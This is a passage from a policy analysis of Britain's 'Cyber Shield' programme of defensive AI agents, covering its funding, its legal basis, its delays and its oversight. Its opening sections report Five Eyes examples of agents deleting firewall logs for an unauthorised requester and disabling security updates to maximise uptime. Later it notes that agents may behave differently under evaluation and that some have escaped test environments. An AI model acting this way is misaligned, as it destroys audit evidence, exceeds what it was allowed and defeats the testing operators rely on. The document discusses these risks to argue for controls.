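Two months before the NCSC published its outline, it and five agencies from the other Five Eyes countries issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, Australia, 2026). They advised organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

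One of their examples would apply equally to a blue agent. A company uses an agent to install patches and lets it write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch on every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that investigators would need. It has permission to delete the logs, but it doesn't check whether the employee has the right to ask for this.

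This is a problem for the arithmetic above, which treated faults as accidents. An attacker can look for the one request in 1,000 that the agent handles badly and then use it every time. Even without an attacker, an agent might pursue its goal in a way nobody wanted. The agencies imagine an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart.

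Their remedies are mostly old security practice, applied more strictly. An agent should have only the access its task needs, and should not be able to alter the logs of its own actions. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and high-impact actions need it in advance. Agents should begin with little autonomy and get more as evidence accumulates, and operators should take it back if things go wrong.

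Taken literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks rules out much of Cyber Shield, because significant changes to a hospital's network or to critical infrastructure are not low-risk. The NCSC signed the guidance in May and proposed the agents in July, so it evidently sees no contradiction. The best defence of its position is that the guidance covers what organisations should do "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", and Cyber Shield is partly a programme to develop them. Cyber Shield's plan to test first and expand later also resembles the gradual increase in autonomy that the agencies recommend.

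That defence works for finding flaws and recommending fixes, and for small changes that an operator can easily reverse, such as the hospital's one-hour lock on an account. It doesn't yet work for significant changes to critical systems, because somebody would first have to show that the agents were safe. The agencies wrote that gaps in current testing methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They also warned that agents may behave differently under evaluation, which would make even a long record of good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety.

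The published plans do not set a standard for moving from one degree to the next. They don't specify how many correct changes an agent must make before it may act without approval, or who will count them. The NCSC's December advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours makes the need for a standard more urgent, because testing, staged release and human approval all take up some of that time.

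The NCSC published more practical advice on 20 August, in interim recommendations that formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It told organisations to work out what could go wrong before deploying an agent, and not to rely only on safeguards built into the model. It also wanted them to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reported. This is reasonable, because AI companies have disclosed cases in which their agents left test environments and reached outside systems.

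An emergency stop is harder to design for agents that defend the whole country than for one hospital's agent, where a shutdown leaves only that hospital relying on its staff. If the NCSC had to switch off every agent that ran on a faulty model, hundreds of organisations would lose their automatic defences at once, and an attacker who learned how to trigger the stop could cause the same loss deliberately. The agents need to leave existing protections in place when they fail, and staff need enough practice to manage without the agents.

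### The regulatory sandbox and the new unit

The word "sandbox" has two meanings here. In the NCSC's August advice, a sandbox is a technical barrier that restricts what an agent can reach. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed or clarified.

HM Treasury wrote that the Budget money for the shield included "scoping for a new regulatory sandbox" to support the use of agentic security tools in critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry. Scoping means working out whether and how to do something, so the government has not yet promised to open the sandbox.

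A sandbox could be one of the more useful parts of the programme. A water company that wants to try a blue agent currently has to consider what its regulator would do if the agent interrupted supply. In a sandbox, the regulator could agree in advance which systems the agent may touch, what evidence the company must collect, and how it will treat an honest mistake. Companies could then share their results, which would help with the shortage of evidence on industrial equipment. The regulator shouldn't relax the rules that protect the public, though, because customers who could lose their water supply won't have agreed to the trial.

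The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which Martin reports is meant to address threats from AI agents acting autonomously. Ministers have not presented the unit as part of Cyber Shield, but it might still matter to the shield, since a defensive agent that shut down a railway by mistake would be a threat of this kind.

Two weeks before the Budget, the Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving agents. It expected that these incidents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The new unit may take over some of that work. If it does, it would be better to keep its staff separate from the people building Cyber Shield, who would otherwise have to investigate their own agents.

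The government is also looking at how organisations could report near misses, as part of the work on AI incidents connected with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the example of the 10,000 changes, testing catches eight faults a day and rollback quickly reverses most of the rest, so the public might never hear about any of them. Those faults are the best available evidence of how the agents go wrong, but operators are unlikely to volunteer that evidence if a regulator might use it against them.

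### Who may change somebody else's computer

The most important law is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, whose stated purpose is to secure computer material against "unauthorised access or modification". A company can authorise an agent to probe and repair its own machines, so the NCSC's principle of owner control avoids much of the legal difficulty.

Authorising an agent to change a network is complicated because few networks have only one owner. A hospital may lease its scanners from a manufacturer that forbids changes to the software, store its records with a cloud company, and pay a contractor to run its email. The hospital can't necessarily authorise an agent to alter any of these. An agent testing the hospital's defences could also use a weak password to get into the contractor's network without permission. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act requires a person to have known that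 the access was unauthorised, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to somebody who started an agent and left it unsupervised.

As in the Fenmouth example, the NCSC can scan a device from outside without consent, but it needs permission to test a flaw on it. Repairing the device without permission would go further still, and the NCSC will be tempted to do so when it can see an exposed machine but can't reach the owner. GCHQ can seek warrants to interfere with computers, but that power is meant for intelligence work and would be an awkward basis for patching a dentist's router. Blocking a malicious domain, the NCSC's own example of national mitigation, is attractive partly because it doesn't require changing anyone's machine.

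Ministers expect to reform the Act through the National Security Bill planned for next year. Martin reports that some people fear the proposals would fail to protect security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's systems so that the owners can fix them. It is unclear whether the reform will cover automated agents. Clearer permission for defensive scanning would help Cyber Shield, but if that permission were broad it would also help criminals, because anyone with a hacking agent could claim to be defending the country.

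Liability for damage is just as unsettled. Suppose the NCSC's agents warn a water company about a flaw, and the company's own agent, which a British supplier built on an American model, closes a connection and stops a pump. The company might blame the supplier for a bad agent, the supplier might blame the model, and both might blame the warning. The joint guidance says the cause can be hard to find when several agents each make part of a decision. The NCSC's summary of it, in New Business, says people are accountable for deciding to deploy an agent, for the access they gave it and for the consequences, so in practice responsibility falls mainly on the operator.

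An operator that expects to pay for every mistake will insist on approving every change, so the system will work only as fast as the on-call engineer can review them. Many operators would probably allow more autonomy if the government or the supplier agreed to share the cost of errors within set limits. The agreement would also have to cover cases where the operator refuses a fix and an intruder exploits the flaw hours later.

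## Whether the money and timetable match the aim

When Jarvis asked AI companies for help in April 2026, the national system had no budget and no completion date. On 24 October, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury announced £60 million for Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities. By early December there was still no official completion date, and the National Cyber Action Plan, which might supply one, was running almost a year late.

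### What £60 million buys

Martin reports that the £60 million is for the "first phase" of Cyber Shield, so ministers presumably expect to spend more later. Of this, £25 million goes to a challenge fund, in which British AI and cyber security companies compete for money to solve a problem the government describes. Such funds usually produce prototypes. That leaves £35 million for everything else, including work on a regulatory sandbox.

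HM Treasury did not say over what period the £35 million would be spent. If an engineer costs £150,000 a year, including equipment and office space, the money would pay for 233 engineers for one year or 47 for five years, with nothing left for computers or AI models. A team of 47 could build some agents and test them thoroughly at a few sites, but it could not look after agents on the networks of several hundred hospitals, power companies and railways.

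Ministers specified the period for other funding. The AI Security Institute's extra £120 million covers four years, or £30 million a year, and the AI Economics Institute gets £23 million over three years, according to Stan. The press release was short and may simply have omitted the period for Cyber Shield's funding.

Cyber Shield is starting small, which is not a failing in itself. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister recalled that Britain's factory inspectorate began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He called it "a modest beginning" and conceded that it was insufficient. He was talking about AI in general, but the description fits Cyber Shield's first phase fairly well.

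The October statement also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in model credits (free use of their models). That is more than three times the government's own money for Cyber Shield, although credits cost the companies less than their face value. HM Treasury listed no such help for the shield. The companies are evidently willing to make large public commitments to a British government project, so general reluctance does not explain why they have made none to Cyber Shield. They may still be negotiating, or they may think helping to change live networks is riskier than helping a laboratory.

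### The NERV Centre

The larger sum, £70 million, is for the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will be part of the NCSC. In security, "exposure" usually means weaknesses an attacker could reach, such as an old server that accepts connections from the internet. HM Treasury said the centre would use AI tools to identify vulnerabilities "across our critical infrastructure and the economy". The centre therefore has a wider remit than Cyber Shield, which Martin describes as covering government and critical infrastructure networks.

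The centre looks like the safer investment. The NCSC already scans important internet addresses, and AI has become very good at finding flaws, so the agency would be expanding something that works. But HM Treasury did not mention fixing the flaws, so the centre may only lengthen operators' backlogs unless it also ranks what it finds.

It's also unclear how the two projects fit together. Finding vulnerabilities is one of Cyber Shield's six capabilities, and the NERV Centre could supply its agents with targets or duplicate their work. HM Treasury gave no opening date for the centre and no deployment date for the shield's tools. It also didn't say whether owners of vulnerable systems would have to act on warnings.

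The government has put more money into a centre that finds flaws than into a programme meant to find and fix them. It has not made public how much of the £60 million will go on repair. This is the most troubling thing about the Budget for practitioners who worry that findings will pile up unread.

### Comparing the sums

The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (3 December 2026) put the Budget's total for cyber defences at £154 million. If that total includes both Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre, they account for £130 million of it. The remaining £24 million would not cover the £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, so officials must have counted at least part of that unit elsewhere. The same press release mentions £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses, which is apparently the money Jarvis announced in April and could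 easily be counted twice when adding up the government's announcements.

The Cabinet Office estimates that cyber attacks cost UK organisations almost £15 billion a year. At that rate, £60 million is the cost of about a day and a half of attacks, and £130 million the cost of just over three days. The spending doesn't have to match the losses to be worthwhile. The first phase would pay for itself if it prevented 0.4% of one year's losses.

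But many of those losses fall on retailers, manufacturers and other businesses that the first phase will not protect. If a tenth (an invented figure) fell on the organisations it does protect, the programme would have to prevent 4% of their losses in one year, or 1% a year for four years. That still seems achievable for a system that works.

Cyber Shield is meant to cover private operators as well as public bodies, but it has less than a third of the funding of the Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers only public bodies. The sum is reasonable for research and trials but far too small for a national system.

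### Who pays to run the agents

Developing an agent is a one-off cost, but operators have to pay to run its model for as long as they use the agent. The $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed in AISI's Zero Energy test gives a rough idea of the price. If red agents made one such attempt each week on 1,000 critical networks, the models would cost about £6.6 million a year. Daily attempts would cost about £47 million a year, more than all the first-phase money left after the challenge fund.

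These figures could be too high, because model prices tend to fall and a routine check needs less work than a full break-in. They also leave out the blue agents, which have to keep watch all day, and the engineers who approve their changes at night.

Ministers have not explained who would pay. The NCSC's plan to move on to commercial products suggests that operators would eventually buy the agents themselves. A power company might recover the cost through bills, if its regulator agreed. A hospital trust would have to cut other spending, and the trusts with the oldest equipment and the greatest need for protection are often short of money. In November the NCSC called for urgent investment in resilience, but trusts that faced an unfunded annual bill after a free trial would be tempted to economise.

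Money for later phases is undecided too. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes the Budget as groundwork for a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review, where Cyber Shield will have to compete for funding with the government's other priorities.

### Five dates for one plan

Companies hoping to learn how Cyber Shield fits into the government's wider policy have been waiting for the National Cyber Action Plan, which should set out who will do what and when. It began as a national cyber strategy, and officials renamed it after the first delays.

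| Expected publication | What happened |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | The government missed the date and later turned the strategy into an action plan |
| April 2026, at CYBERUK | Jarvis promised it for the summer instead |
| July 2026 | The plan was close to publication, but ministers postponed it amid Keir Starmer's resignation |
| Mid-November 2026 | Ministers delayed it again, for unclear reasons |
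| 9 December 2026 | On 3 December the Cabinet Office said Jarvis would launch it "next week" |

A change of prime minister reasonably excuses the July delay, but not the others. A government spokesperson declined to discuss the timing of the November delay and said ministers remained committed to publishing the plan. They had not published it by 5 December, and its contents on Cyber Shield are unknown.

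Martin understands that it has three pillars, Threat, Growth and Resilience, and people familiar with it expect it to draw on a lecture Horne gave in June. Horne divided cyberspace into near, mid and far. The near space is each organisation's own defences, the mid space is the shared infrastructure of cloud, technology and telecoms companies, and the far space is offensive action against attackers. He wanted the government and the mostly private owners of the shared infrastructure to "harden" it together. Cyber Shield's agents would work mainly in the near space, while its national blocking of malicious domains belongs in the mid space.

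The Cabinet Office has also announced that the plan will ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Medium and large businesses will have to report ransomware attacks, whereas the original proposal covered every victim. Both measures need the National Security Bill, so they will not take effect when Jarvis launches the plan. The ban would make early containment more valuable, because a hospital could no longer pay criminals to unlock its records.

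The delays have probably not held up Cyber Shield much. The NCSC published its outline in July and the Treasury funded the first phase in October, both without the plan. The delays are better evidence of how well the government keeps to its own deadlines. Sources told Martin that the critical details would be in the plan's implementation schedule, and operators need those details before they can budget for agents or hire staff.

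### Who is now responsible

On 8 July, *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) named DSIT and the NCSC as the developers of Cyber Shield. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and reorganised the departments in his first week. DSIT, which had existed for only three years, was gone within about two weeks of the article.

DSIT's cyber security team moved to DCMS with its staff and funding, as the team's September newsletter confirmed. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and science and industrial technology went to a new business department. The NCSC stayed in GCHQ, which gave the project some continuity.

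A written answer of 8 June lists Jarvis as Defence Secretary, but the Treasury's October statement and the Cabinet Office's December press release both list him as Security Minister. If he did leave that post, he has since returned to it. He is due to launch the plan he promised in April. Baroness Lloyd is still the Cyber Minister. Narayan, formerly a junior minister at DSIT, is now the AI minister and attends Cabinet without being a full member. John Healey, as Chancellor, provided the money.

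Jarvis is therefore the most obvious person to answer for Cyber Shield, but no published document appears to make any single minister responsible for it. If a trial interrupted a town's water supply, MPs could question Jarvis, Lloyd or Narayan, and each could reasonably refer them to one of the others.

After the reorganisation, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK, in *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, that cyber security had moved to a department "where it doesn't feature in the name or the primary remit". She also asked whether AISI and the NCSC could still work closely together when responsibility for AI and cyber policy is split. Jake Taylor of the security company Filigran, however, saw some logic in the move, since DCMS now deals with telecoms and other digital infrastructure.

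Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, worried that the government had spread AI policy so thinly that nobody would be able to grasp it. He heard from a consultant who works with the government and did not expect to get anything done before September or October.

Carter's worry about AISI and the NCSC has not come true so far, at least in public. The two bodies published their work on the Zero Energy test together on 1 December. The consultant's forecast fits the record better, since Cyber Shield produced few visible results between the July outline and the October funding. However, government programmes are often quiet in August even without a reorganisation.

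### The charge of complacency

On 16 November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) concluded that "the Government appears complacent and the UK is underprepared" in the face of potentially catastrophic risks. The committee was judging the country's preparations for every kind of emergency, so this is not a verdict on cyber policy in particular. One of its complaints was that Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China. The committee ordered the report to be printed on 29 October, the day after the Budget, so it had little chance to consider the new cyber money.

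Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director at the Government Cyber Unit, told the committee that the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". His admission is hard to dismiss because he is one of the officials responsible for improving that resilience. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, answered "no" when asked whether the government's plans were adequate to the severity of the cyber threat.

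A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the government was already taking the kind of action the committee had called for. Officials separately told Martin that the repeated delays to cyber policy gave a misleading impression, because substantial work was under way. They have a point, because since April the government has published a design, found money for a first phase and tested new models. The two pilots that the Cabinet Office reported in October have also led to repairs.

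Ministers and officials keep issuing alarming warnings, so "complacent" is probably the wrong word for them. The stronger criticism is that they act much more slowly than the warnings imply. Baroness Northover, a member of the committee, called the continued absence of the action plan "not just frustrating" but "serious".

### Whether public bodies are ready

Brunton-Spall's evidence matters to Cyber Shield because agents need an accurate list of machines, records of who logged in and when, and someone with the authority to approve a change. An organisation with very low resilience often lacks all of these. Galbraith (2026) similarly argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of the shield and the NERV Centre depends on execution as well as technology.

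The government's plan to improve its own cyber security will take years. Under the Government Cyber Action Plan, the Government Cyber Unit and its central services should be in place by April 2027, with improvements continuing through 2029 and beyond, the Rugby Observer reports. Many public bodies will therefore still be working on basic security during Cyber Shield's first trials. A few days before the Cabinet Office announced the ransom ban, the Department for Work and Pensions disclosed a cyber incident, though officials do not think it involved ransomware.

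The NCSC's trials need to include some badly prepared organisations before ministers decide on a wider launch, because a good result at a bank with 300 security staff would be weak evidence that the agents would work at a district council with two. The NCSC will be tempted to choose well-run organisations, where the agents are most likely to succeed, and that would be sensible for the first few months.

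### How to check the five-year aim

The five-year aim reported in the press in May runs to about mid-2031. The NCSC's stated purpose, quoted by SecurityWeek in July, is to use frontier AI to "identify, reduce and resolve our national cyber risk". Nobody could check in 2031 whether the programme had done that, because cyber risk never goes away. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) recommends a single resilience strategy with "measurable objectives", which Cyber Shield would also benefit from.

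Some of the dates below are official, and the others are reasonable tests of whether the programme is on course.

| Date | What to look for | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | An action plan that gives Cyber Shield a responsible minister, dates and targets | Officials' current publication date |
| April 2027 | A working Government Cyber Unit and central services | The Government Cyber Action Plan |
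| The next spending review | Money for later phases and for running costs | HM Treasury, without a date |
| End of 2027 | Agents that recommend fixes on several live networks, with published results | A suggested test |
| November 2028 | Agents that contain intruders within preset limits at some critical operators | The NCSC's two-year warning |
| Mid-2031 | Agents at most critical operators, sharing information and making routine repairs | Press reports of the five-year aim |

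If the NCSC's two-year warning and the five-year aim are both right, AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure will begin in 2028, about two and a half years before the shield is complete. An unfinished shield could still be useful by then. For example, an agent that can isolate an office laptop at night would already help. But if the programme spent those years on research and delivered everything in 2031, it would be late by the NCSC's own estimate.

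The government could judge the programme's progress by how long the typical serious flaw stays open after an agent finds it, how many of the agents' changes engineers have to reverse, and how many operators let the agents act without asking. The number of vulnerabilities found would be a poor measure, because better models will raise it whatever the programme does. The government could start now with the two departmental pilots, by publishing how long the 1,000 repairs took and how many of the tools' findings were false alarms.
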